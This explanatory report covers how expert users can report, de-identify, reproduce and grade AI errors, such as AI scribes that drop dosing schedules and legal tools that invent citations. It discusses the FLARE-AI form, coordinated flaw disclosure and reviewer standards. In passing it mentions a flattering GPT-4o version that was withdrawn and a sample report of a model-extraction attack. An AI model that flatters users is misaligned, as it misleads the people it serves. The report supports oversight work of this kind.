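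The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The rise began around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues then asked how early a monitor could have detected the rise, and designed one called PuLSE.

PuLSE works like a gambler who bets every day that a topic has become more common. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies the stake each day by

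1 + λ(x − m)

Here x is the topic's share of that day's posts, m is its earlier average plus a 5% margin, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the program sets from previous days. The monitor raises an alert when the stake reaches 10. If the topic hasn't grown beyond the margin, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. This limit on false alarms holds even though the program checks every day indefinitely. Monitoring more topics requires a higher alert threshold for each.

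This method could have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o. This is good evidence that public posts contained a usable signal, but not that anyone would have acted on it. The researchers chose the therapy topic knowing what had happened. A monitor that used only features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts never raised an alert, because those features described later posts about therapy poorly. Some news outlets were already writing about chatbot therapy in late 2024, though mostly through personal stories.

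The alert also came more than five months after GPT-4o's release, and the formula helps explain why. If a topic's share jumps from 1% to 3% of posts, the stake grows by only about 2% a day, even with the largest bet allowed, and takes about 120 days to reach 10. For a specialist error that rises from 0.03% to 0.3% of posts, reaching 10 would take more than two years. An administrator interested in AI scribes should therefore run the test only on posts about scribes, where a missing schedule might make up 5% of them.

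The study's spam filter, which dropped posts with fewer than two comments, would also remove many expert reports. It would discard the rheumatologist's complaint, for example, if nobody replied to it.

### The bias towards good posts

People post about what seems new or makes them angry, and Dai and colleagues say r/ChatGPT contains whatever users find "worth posting about" at the time. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% of the forum while programmers were increasingly using AI. The researchers suggest that using AI for programming had become routine, or that programmers had moved to specialised forums. Posts mentioning hallucinations (made-up facts) rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. The word "hallucination" became better known, and people may have come to expect accuracy, so the sevenfold rise doesn't mean that ChatGPT had started making up seven times as much.

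Strong feelings distort complaints even more. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people complained in 1,332 posts about the new model, the removal of the old one or lost conversations. At least 406 of these posts, or 30.5%, involved emotional support or attachment. In OpenAI's own research, such use made up about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Dai and colleagues reasonably take the gap as evidence of how much this use matters to people, but the posts would give a badly wrong estimate of how often GPT-5 failed at different tasks.

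Drug safety has the same problem. Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016), in *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, compared reviews on a patient website with reports to the FDA. For pain linked to the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, 2.5% of the online reviews described serious events, against 38.2% of the FDA reports. The reviewers were also about ten years younger on average.

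AI errors are especially unlikely to reach a forum when nobody is watching the AI work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer working with Claude Code notices poor work and corrects it, while in an automated process the error goes unnoticed until several tasks later. By then the programmer may not know which tool caused it, and has little to post.

Ordinary users find problems that professional testers miss. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), by Shen and colleagues, introduced that term for when people detect and investigate biased or harmful behaviour in a product while using it in daily life. The researchers found 15 cases and studied four closely, all involving software that crops photographs or platforms that show ratings. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes several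 cases in which users caught what expert auditors had not. "Expert" here means somebody trained to audit software, so a doctor using an AI scribe would count as an everyday user.

These cases can't show how often public complaints succeed, because the researchers started from prominent examples and would probably have missed audits that ended after a few posts. Image cropping is also unusually easy for a crowd to test, since anyone can upload another photograph and post the result. A doctor can't ask strangers to repeat her consultation, but she could write a fictional one that shows the same error.

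### The WEB-RADR test

The largest test of social media as a source of drug warnings gave discouraging results. In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (2018), Caster, Dietrich and colleagues reported on the WEB-RADR project's analysis of 75 drugs. They collected Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015, 4.3 million for one set of drugs and 2.0 million for another. Software extracted drug and reaction names, and the researchers used standard statistical tests to look for suspicious pairs. They ran the same tests on reports in VigiBase, the WHO's database, and compared both sets of results with known risks.

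| Measure | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the project's own set of 200 confirmed signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Accuracy on 62 changes to US drug labels | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Confirmed signals found early, at best | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| Label changes found early, at best | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

The accuracy score is the probability that a test ranks a real risk above a false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the posts did about as well as that. VigiBase did only moderately well, but it found at least twice as many of the risks early. Caster and colleagues concluded that broad searches of Twitter and Facebook performed poorly and shouldn't take resources from other safety work.

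The software of the time was part of the problem because it mostly looked for matching strings of text. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, calls this method extremely basic even for its day and argues that using it severely weakens the conclusion. A current language model would easily interpret "my legs are killing me since the new statin", so the WEB-RADR scores probably understate what posts can now provide. But better software can't recover what people never posted, and the posts would still skew toward younger people and less serious reactions.

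Posts about AI can also contain the error itself, such as faulty code that other programmers can run, which makes individual posts more useful than WEB-RADR would suggest. Statistics across millions of posts benefit less, because they are still biased by who posts and what those people find interesting.

Smaller studies suggest using forums to find unexpected problems. French researchers found in *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums* that forum posts contained less information than reports in the national drug-safety database but more unexpected reactions. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* treats forums as a secondary source that can reinforce a signal from official reports. An AI reporting scheme could use forums in both ways. If three doctors have reported missing tapering steps through the feedback button, the administrator can search the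 forums for that error. If a new kind of error appears on a forum, the hospital can look for it in its own notes.

### Lists that specialists keep

Some experts keep lists of AI errors in their own field. The best-known is a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer, maintains it with tips from other people who follow the courts.

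A decision gets an entry only if the court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on invented material; an allegation by the other side isn't enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions, at his discretion, for decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out false citations that have nothing to do with AI. The entries give the court, the date, who used the AI, what kind of material was false and what the court did about it. In one from April 2026, a lawyer in California who had used a LexisNexis product cited three invented cases and had to pay $2,500.

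The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it had 1,398, and by 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). That is about five new entries a day since May. More people are using AI for legal work, judges and opposing lawyers have learned to check for invented cases, and more people send Charlotin decisions, so the growth doesn't show that AI models invent more cases than they used to.

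A judge's finding is far stronger evidence of an error than a forum post, because somebody looked for the cited case and couldn't find it, and the person who cited it usually had a chance to reply. But hardly any entries can be traced to a model. Of the 50 newest in early May 2026, 42 listed the AI tool as "Implied" and four as "Unidentified". Only four named a product or company, one of them as "Claude or ChatGPT", and none gave a version. Entries are dated by the decision, which may come months after the AI wrote the text, so even a named product may have changed several times in between.

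A developer therefore can't use the list to find out whether an update made its model more or less likely to invent cases, and a law firm can't use it to choose between products. Legal research tools that look up documents before answering still gave false information in 17% to 33% of answers, according to a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The list can't show whether these tools have improved, because it includes only errors that reached a court and were caught there. If a lawyer finds a false citation and deletes it before filing, the error never appears in the list. Of the 50 newest entries, 28 involved people representing themselves, who may be less able to check citations.

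The list is still useful for designing tests. The false material it records includes invented quotations and misdescribed decisions as well as non-existent cases, and the court documents often contain the exact wording. A tester could give current models the same legal question and see whether they make the same mistake.

Judges could make the entries much easier to trace. They already order lawyers to explain false citations, and in the same order they could ask which product and version the lawyers used, on what date, and what they typed. Charlotin could then fill in a column that is now almost empty. Parts of the answer might be confidential between lawyer and client, but the product's name and the date rarely would be.

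## Designing the report form and sending reports on

Each extra question on a report form can help the person who investigates the error, but it also makes some people give up before they send anything. A doctor who opens the form between two patients may close it when she sees thirty questions. The administrator of a voluntary scheme can only ask for details, while a judge can order a lawyer to name the product that produced a fake citation.

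Suppose 100 doctors start a form and each required question makes 5% of those remaining give up. A form with six questions would bring in about 74 reports, and one with 20 questions about 36. If 30% of the 74 contain enough information to investigate, about 22 are useful. Adding a seventh question, about the product's version, would cut the total to about 70, but if it doubled the useful share to 60%, about 42 would be useful. With these numbers, a question is worth adding even if it raises the useful share only from 30% to 32%. In practice, how many doctors give up depends on the question, since picking a product from a list takes seconds and finding a transcript may take ten minutes.

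More detail doesn't always help the recipient either. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the security reports that people now produce with AI tools and send to curl, the widely used data-transfer software that Stenberg maintains. The reports are easy to generate, but each takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Many are duplicates, because several people run the same tools. A form should therefore focus on what only the reporter has, such as the faulty draft and what she dictated. An AI can fill a box headed "describe the risks" with plausible paragraphs that contain no useful information for the vendor.

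### What existing forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems, whose forms range from 7 to 53 fields. The table shows some of them, with FLARE-AI, the team's own form, in the last row.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
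| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates repairs to software | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS, which tracks attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| OECD's proposed framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The OECD's framework covers more kinds of information than MITRE's form, even though it has little more than half as many fields and requires only seven of them. Much of the burden of filling out a long form comes from poor design, which an administrator can fix without losing any information the recipient needs.

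Few forms record the version and access route in a standard way, so the recipient of a report about "Claude" may have to write back to ask whether it concerns Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. The recipient can't do this if the reporter left no address, though only three of the twelve systems (Anthropic's, CERT's and the AI Incident Database's) accept anonymous reports. Recipients said they need to know whether a flaw is already public when deciding what to handle first, but only CERT and Google ask for this.

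Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted fewer questions, and people who receive them wanted more detail. Several of the resulting changes would help any form:

- An "unknown" option, because people who don't know the model will otherwise pick a wrong one.
- "Potential policy violations" instead of "policy violations", which sounded as if the reporter were admitting to something.
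- Separate ratings of harm to one person and harm to society. Flattery from a chatbot may barely affect one user but matter a great deal across millions.
- A description beside each uploaded file, so that the recipient knows what it shows.

The 32 organisations included AI developers, universities, security bodies and incident databases, but no hospital, law firm or medical society. This is partly why FLARE-AI suits security researchers better than doctors.

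### How FLARE-AI works

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper that led to FLARE-AI, proposed a form that would be quick to fill in and still give recipients the information they need. FLARE-AI is designed to do both by changing its questions to suit the case.

The form opens with three yes/no questions. Two are about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody with bad intent could use it. Those answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A doctor who restored a missing tapering schedule before signing would answer no to both, so hers would presumably be a hazard report. The remaining question is about child sexual abuse material. If the answer is yes, the form stops the ordinary report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can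 itself be a crime.

The reporter then identifies the AI system and can leave contact details. The form always requires six fields: the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, the time and an identifier for the reporter. Some cases require one or two more. Everything else is optional, and much of it appears only when relevant. The doctor would not see the questions about an attacker's methods and resources. If she chose "psychological" as the impact, the form would offer narrower choices, such as harassment. It would also show the usage policies of the product she selected, so she wouldn't have to look for them.

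At the end, FLARE-AI produces a JSON-LD file, which is ordinary text with a standard label on each piece of information and links to related data, such as the developer's page about the model. A database can read the severity or the product's name from the file without anyone retyping it, and conversion tools can rearrange the fields for recipients that use another format.

Standard labels don't guarantee precise answers. Longpre and colleagues' sample file describes an attack that extracted part of OpenAI's models. The file lists the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a model that OpenAI released in several versions, and the product as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which covers three ways of reaching the model. A developer would still have to ask which of the three the reporter had used.

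The reporter can download the file and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI doesn't store it. Or she can choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases, with the likely ones already ticked, and send the report to all of them at once.

The evidence so far that this works comes from early prototypes. Security researchers used them to report real flaws they had found earlier, and pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed. Because these researchers were invited specialists who had agreed to complete the form, the sessions couldn't show how many busy people would abandon it. The team has not yet compared the form with others.

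FLARE-AI was publicly available by December 2026, but only its form was fully working at the last published update. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched it on 1 July as a live demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Reporters have to download the file and send it to any other recipient themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight (*You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, 2026) that such schemes also have to handle large numbers of minor reports and need the backing of credible organisations.

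### What a form for domain experts should add

Security report forms usually include questions about how to repeat an attack and what an attacker could gain. A form for doctors or lawyers needs different questions.

**What should the output have been, and how do you know?** The exact correction tells the vendor which words were missing, and the vendor can turn it into a test. Some forms ask what the system was meant to do, but an answer like "write an accurate note" doesn't identify the missing words. The expert's source determines how someone else can check the correction. The recipient can check a missing dose against the recording and look up an overruled case in a law library. If the source is the expert's own judgment, the recipient will need a second expert.

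Reporters should state their field on the form, because a cardiologist's report about a heart drug deserves more weight than her report about chemotherapy. They should also rate separately how confident they are that there is an error and how confident they are about its consequences.

The form should ask what would probably have happened if nobody had noticed the error. Experts catch many errors before they do harm, so a form that asks only about actual harm would make these errors look trivial. The form should also ask for the worst plausible consequence, but that answer alone would do little to separate serious errors from minor ones, because almost any medical error could kill somebody.

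**Would most colleagues in your field call this an error?** Experts often disagree about shortened sentences but rarely about wrong doses. The answer is only the reporter's guess, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. Still, an answer of "some would disagree" is a useful sign that the report may concern a preference. If a colleague has looked at the output, the form should record that separately.

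A hospital could require only the correction and ask for the other details by message that evening, much as drug-safety staff follow up on incomplete reports. Because FLARE-AI is open source, a medical society could also add these questions to its own copy.

### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented, including the product. A rheumatologist writes on a doctors' forum:

> Our new AI scribe can't be trusted with steroids. Nearly sent someone home with no taper. How is this legal?

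The post may alarm other doctors, but the vendor can't do anything with it. It could describe a missing schedule, a wrong dose or a drug that the scribe left out altogether, in any of a dozen products. The same doctor could instead send this report:

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Example Scribe 4.2, installed 3 November 2026 | Product |
| Underlying model | Unknown | Vendor, if asked |
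| Access route | Hospital record system; sound recorded on the clinic's phone app | Product |
| Date of error | November 2026, after the update | Product |
| Task | Draft the treatment plan after a follow-up visit | Product |
| Relevant background | Patient has taken prednisone for seven months, so stopping suddenly is dangerous | Doctor |
| What the doctor said | "Stay on ten milligrams for four more weeks, then go down by one milligram every four weeks. Don't stop suddenly." | Product, from the transcript |
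| What the scribe wrote | "Taper prednisone as discussed." | Product |
| Correct text | "Prednisone 10 mg daily for four weeks, then reduce by 1 mg every four weeks. Do not stop suddenly." | Product, from the doctor's edit; doctor confirms |
| Source of the correction | Recording of the visit; the clinic deletes it after 30 days | Doctor |
| Reporter's field | Rheumatology; prescribes steroids every week | Doctor's profile |
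| Confidence | Certain about the omission; fairly confident that it could cause harm | Doctor |
| Consequence if unnoticed | Most likely, the patient phones to ask for the doses; at worst, she stops suddenly and needs hospital care | Doctor |
| Would colleagues agree? | Yes; one has compared the transcript with the draft and agrees | Doctor |
| Actual harm | None; the doctor restored the schedule before signing | Doctor |
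| Earlier cases | Two others this month; she didn't keep the drafts | Doctor |
| Attempts to repeat | Dictated a fictional visit three times; the steps were missing twice | Doctor, optional |
| Suspected cause | The November update; a guess | Doctor, optional |
| Sharing | Vendor may contact her through the hospital's safety office; public databases may receive a summary | Doctor |

The doctor doesn't have to write most of this. The product can fill in the technical details and both versions of the text, and she can answer several questions by choosing from a list. The vendor can now verify the error independently, and it knows how long it has to ask the clinic to keep the recording. Her theory about the update has its own row, separate from the error.

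The report doesn't show how often the scribe drops a schedule. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, makes this kind of limit clear by calling a report based on one sample or a handful an "issue" and reserving "measurement" for a quantitative test with data and a metric. The rheumatologist's report is an "issue" under this definition, even with her three fictional visits.

### Removing personal details without losing the evidence

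The report above contains no name, but the note behind it does. Suppose the original, also invented, begins:

> Mrs Hannah Cole, 71, seen Tuesday 10 November at Millbrook. On prednisone since 14 April for polymyalgia, now 10 mg. Daughter Ruth fills her pill box.

A nervous administrator might black out every name, number and date, including the dose and the length of treatment. The vendor would then have no way to see why a missing schedule was dangerous. A better version keeps the facts that the error depends on:

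> Woman in her seventies, on prednisone for seven months for polymyalgia, now 10 mg. Daughter fills her pill box.

The dates have become a length of time, which is all the vendor needs. If the order of events matters, the doctor can number the days from the first visit: day 1, day 29, day 57. The word "daughter" can stay, because a scribe sometimes attributes one person's words to another, and a blank would hide that mistake. If the error concerns a name, the doctor should substitute one that could cause the same confusion. Replacing "Ruth" with "Person A" would remove the evidence that the scribe had transcribed "Ruth" as "roof".

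Sound recordings are harder to share, because a voice can identify a patient, and a recording of someone else saying the same words may not trigger the same mistake. The hospital can keep the original and let the vendor's investigator listen to it under supervision. If the error is in the summary, the transcript may be enough to investigate it.

The hospital should then run the cleaned version through the product again. If the schedule disappears again, the hospital can send that version and its output as the main evidence. If it doesn't, either the error happens only sometimes or one of the removed details helped cause it. The hospital should say so in the report and keep the original, as far as its privacy rules allow.

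Lawyers have to keep different facts. Suppose a chatbot's memo relies on an overruled case in a dispute between a named bakery and a pregnant employee it dismissed. The lawyer can remove the parties' names, the town and the sum of money, but she has to keep the country, the date of the dismissal and the legal question, because the correct answer depends on them. She should also keep the name of the overruled case, since it is public and anyone checking the report needs it. But a lawyer's duty of confidence can cover facts as well as names. If the remaining facts would still reveal the client's affairs, she should ask the chatbot only the legal question and report that answer if it contains the same error.

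FLARE-AI's design includes an automatic scan for personal information in free text. The scan can catch a phone number, but it could easily miss an identifying description such as "the only vet on the island". Somebody who knows the case should read the report before it is sent on.

### Sending one report to several organisations

The rheumatologist's scribe may run on a model from another company, and rival scribes may use the same model. If the model tends to shorten schedules, one vendor's fix won't protect patients whose doctors use the other scribes. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the reporter usually has to contact each company herself. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

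Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a central body to pass reports to every developer concerned. FLARE-AI automates part of this job. When a report names a model, the software suggests sending the report to the model's developer and the relevant agencies and databases. But the rheumatologist doesn't know which model her scribe uses, so the software couldn't identify the developer. Longpre and colleagues don't address flaws that pass from one company's model into another's product, leaving them for future work.

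People have to fill this gap. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's system for handling software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT specialists review each report, consider whether other products share the weakness and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with the companies affected. They can also give the flaw a public reference number. This process suits an attack that works on five chatbots. A tapering schedule dropped by an AI scribe probably falls outside CERT's usual work, but a patient-safety organisation could do the same job for AI scribes if vendors told it which models they use.

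A US bill, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme that could eventually collect such reports. Three members of the House introduced it on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists common definitions, technical standards and a national database among the bill's aims. The bill covers AI failures as well as vulnerabilities, so a dropped schedule could qualify.

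The recipients don't all need the same version. For the rheumatologist's report, a sensible division would be:

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's safety office | Full report, with the link to the patient's record | Warn doctors, keep the recording, check whether any patient came to harm |
| Scribe vendor | Cleaned report, version and session number | Find its own logs, repeat the error, repair the product |
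| Developer of the underlying model | Cleaned text and the fictional visit | Test whether the model itself drops the steps |
| Public database | Short summary without the session number | Let other hospitals look for the same error |

Every copy should carry the same report number, which FLARE-AI's file format already includes, so that nobody later counts one missing schedule as four.

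## Checking and grading single reports

When the rheumatologist's report of a missing tapering schedule reaches the hospital's safety office, it is still one doctor's account. A reviewer has to check it before it counts towards anything. The cheapest checks should come first, because they can settle many reports quickly:

1. **Completeness:** Does the report name the product and date, and include both the wrong output and the correct one? If not, the reviewer should ask the same day, before the clinic deletes the recording.
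2. **Duplicates:** Has somebody already reported this event, as opposed to the same error in another patient's note?
3. **Reproduction:** Does the error come back when somebody runs the same input again?
4. **Correctness:** Was the output wrong, by a standard that applies to every report?
5. **Severity:** What could have happened if nobody had noticed?
6. **Cause:** Did the error come from the model, the product's settings, a document the product retrieved, or the user?

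If a patient has come to harm, the hospital should warn its doctors first and finish the checks afterwards.

The seven experienced maintainers who handle security reports for the curl software check them in a similar order (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). On average, they first reply within an hour. If a report seems to have merit, they question the reporter, run any code that came with it, and agree on a severity grade with the reporter. They also draft a fix early, partly to make sure they have understood the problem. Reports that turn out to describe ordinary bugs go to the public bug tracker. A hospital could likewise send a complaint about layout to IT support instead of closing it.

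### Reproducing an error that comes and goes

If the hospital has the recording and the scribe's original draft, comparing them is enough to prove that the error happened. Rerunning the scribe on the recording shows how often it happens. Reproducing the error matters more when the reporter has only pasted text into a form, because then it may be the only evidence that the product wrote that text.

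A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, favoring more likely ones. Developers can make the model always pick the most likely token instead, but its output for the same prompt can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this remaining variation to how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

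*The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* reports that in one of the company's tests, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation barely affects tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1 and most affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. An error that the model is almost certain to make should therefore recur nearly every time, while a borderline one will appear in only some runs.

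Developers can remove the variation if they accept lower throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a setup that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model but handled about 61.5% less traffic. Such a setup would help a developer prove that a particular version produced a particular text, but it wouldn't show how often the error occurs in ordinary use, where conditions vary.

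To estimate that, the investigator has to run the input many times. If an error occurs in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

An error that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 runs (0.95^20). The investigator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Share of runs with the error | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
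|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

A doctor who repeats her dictation three times without seeing the error has learned very little, because an error that occurs in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of not appearing in three. Even 20 clean runs are compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%, so the reviewer should record the error as "not seen in 20 runs" rather than "false". A 5% error rate still matters, because a clinic that dictates 40 tapering schedules a month would lose about two of them.

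The investigator should define the error before the first run, for instance as "the draft lacks the dose or the interval between reductions". Otherwise, she may count a draft as an error when it is only clumsily worded. A model can screen 59 drafts, and a clinician can then check those it flags and a few it passes.

### When the version no longer exists

An investigator can only rerun a model version that is still available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to the retired models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make old models public again. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments.

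So Anthropic could in principle test an old model long after a hospital has lost access to it. But the weights alone wouldn't recreate an AI scribe, because its drafts also depend on the vendor's instructions to the model, the transcription software and the settings. The vendor would have to keep copies of those too. A product can get worse even when the models behind it stay the same, as Claude Code did in the spring of 2026.

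The safest course is to rerun the input within days of the report and save every output with its date. If the version that produced the error is no longer available, the reviewer can still confirm the error from the recording and the original draft, and test whether the current version makes it too. Without the recording or the draft, the report has to stay unverified.

### How the reviewer's standard changes the count

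Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial scribes shows how much the number of errors depends on the person or model checking them. The scribes wrote 565 notes from 142 consultations, most of them in August 2026. A language model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

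Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each candidate, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed. Only 618 candidates survived, from 177 notes (31.3% of the total). Because several searches could find the same mistake, the 618 represent roughly 265 distinct errors.

Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewer's instruction, from strict to lenient, and the share of sampled candidate errors that were verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes with at least one verified error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Under the strict instruction, Claude had to reject a candidate if Claude was uncertain or if the note was at all defensible, for example as a normal convention or a justified inference. Under the lenient one, it had to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor.

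The choice of model also mattered, but less. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 verified 17.8% of the candidates and found errors in 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many notes as Claude did.

Strict review is also more likely to keep errors that are easy to check. In the full audit, 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and measurements survived review, but only 4.5% of suspected cases in which the scribe recorded a plan or possibility as definite or already done did. The second kind can be just as dangerous. For example, one note recorded a heart test as complete when the clinic had not yet arranged it.

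Two clinicians, a physician author of the study and an independent clinician, checked samples of the verified errors and upheld all but one. However, they also judged all 13 of the candidates they saw that the models had rated important but rejected to be real errors. The strict standard may have excluded many real errors, or the clinicians may have tended to accept whatever they were shown, since between them they rejected only one of 46 items. The samples contained no deliberately false claims, which could have shown which explanation was right.

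The audit has other limits:

- The consultations were simulated or scripted, and the scribes had no patient records. Leaving out the invented names, sexes and dates, which a record might have prevented, lowers the 31.3% to 24.8%.
- The rate varied from 13.5% to 43.4% between the sources of the consultations, so the overall figure depends on the mixture.
- Models did the searching, so errors that they never proposed are missing from the count.
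- Fox and colleagues ran the review once and didn't measure how much a second run would differ.
- They didn't apply the same review to notes written by doctors.
- They sell AI evaluation tools, although they used none of their own products in the study.

None of these limits explains the jump from 9.3% to 79.0%, because the notes, the candidates and the model stayed the same. An administrator therefore has to fix and publish the review standard before counting any reports. Suppose a hospital receives 20 reports of the same error each month and warns its doctors once five are confirmed. At the audit's rates, a strict reviewer would confirm about two and a lenient one about 16, so the warning would depend on who was reviewing that month. The gap would probably be smaller for real reports, since a doctor who was in the room is more reliable than a model making thousands of guesses, but a change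 of reviewer could still be mistaken for a change in the scribe.

The standard should answer at least these questions:

- What does the reviewer compare the output with: a recording, a transcript, a law library?
- Do minor errors count?
- Is information missing if it appears in the wrong section? Fox and colleagues looked again at 40 rejected omissions and found that in 10 cases the models had rejected them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.
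- What does the reviewer do when she is unsure?

The administrator can try the standard on 30 old reports before adopting it. If the standard changes later, reviewers should grade a sample of earlier reports under both versions so that readers can see how much of any rise or fall comes from the new rules.

### When experts disagree

Experts will still disagree on some things even with a published standard. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine. Their agreement score was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

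Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. The two models in the audit agreed on 86.2% of the candidates, but Claude rejected 90.6% and GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3%. Two reviewers who rejected candidates at random at those rates would agree this often:

0.906 × 0.813 + 0.094 × 0.187 = 0.754

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes the share of agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.862 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.44, which is only moderate. An administrator who rejects most reports should publish kappa as well as the percentage agreement.

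For serious or contested reports, two specialists in the relevant field should judge the case separately, without seeing each other's verdict or the reporter's name. If they disagree, the administrator should find out why before calling in a third person:

- **They disagree about a fact.** One thinks the doctor said "fifteen" and the other "fifty". They should listen to the recording again.
- **They disagree about the standard.** One counts a shortened sentence as an error and the other doesn't. The administrator should decide, and write the decision into the standard so that the next such case gets the same answer.
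- **They disagree about good practice.** One thinks a chatbot's suggested taper was too fast and the other thinks it was acceptable. A third specialist can give an opinion, but if competent doctors really do differ, the honest verdict is "disputed".

A majority vote would hide these differences. In the audit, the third model settled 812 disagreements and confirmed an error in 195 of them, so almost a third of the 618 verified errors rested on a split decision. Publishing unanimous and split verdicts separately would let readers judge how reliable the total is.

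The administrator should also slip in a few fictional reports that complain about correct drafts. A reviewer who upholds these is accepting reports too readily. This takes some specialist time, but it tests what the clinicians' samples in the audit did not settle.

### Grading severity

Fox and colleagues used three grades. An error was critical if it would plausibly change treatment or safety, supporting if it made the record worse without changing what happened next, and peripheral if it had no plausible consequence. Of the 617 graded errors, 476 were critical, 140 supporting and one peripheral. The share of critical errors is high partly because earlier filters had removed most trivial candidates. Even so, a scale that puts 77% of errors in the top grade doesn't help much in deciding which to deal with first.

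When the two clinicians graded some of the same errors, they matched the original grade in 16 of 20 cases and 9 of 12. They never differed from it by more than one grade, but when they did differ, the physician author always graded higher and the independent clinician always graded lower. Small differences in severity may therefore reflect who did the grading.

A scale for expert reports could split the top grade in two and set a minimum probability for an outcome to count. In the example below, the reviewer picks the worst outcome she would expect in at least one in 20 cases if nobody caught the error.

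| Grade | Outcome | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Death, permanent injury or another loss that nobody can reverse | The note gives ten times the correct insulin dose | The memo gives the wrong deadline for appealing a deportation |
| Serious | Hospital care, or a large loss that the person can recover from | The note omits the prednisone schedule | The claim rests on an overruled case |
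| Moderate | Delay, extra work or brief discomfort | The referral goes to the wrong clinic | A wrong page reference takes an hour to trace |
| Minor | No practical consequence | A sentence is clumsy | The memo misspells a judge's name |

The missing prednisone schedule is serious if the reviewer thinks one patient in 20 would stop the drug suddenly and need hospital care, even if the other 19 would phone to ask for the doses. The "one in 20" is a judgement, but writing it down helps two reviewers find out why their grades differ.

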